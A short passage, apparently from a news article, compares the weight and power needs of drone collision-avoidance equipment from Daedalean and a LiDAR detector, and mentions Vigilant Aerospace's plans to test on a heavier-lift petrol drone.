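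Weight also limits which of these systems a drone can carry. According to Gouverneur, Daedalean's equipment weighs about 4.5 kilograms with a camera and uses 200 watts. That is too much for the DJI M300, which can carry Manduhu and colleagues' LiDAR detector. Vigilant Aerospace plans to continue testing on a petrol-powered drone that can carry more than 27 kilograms.
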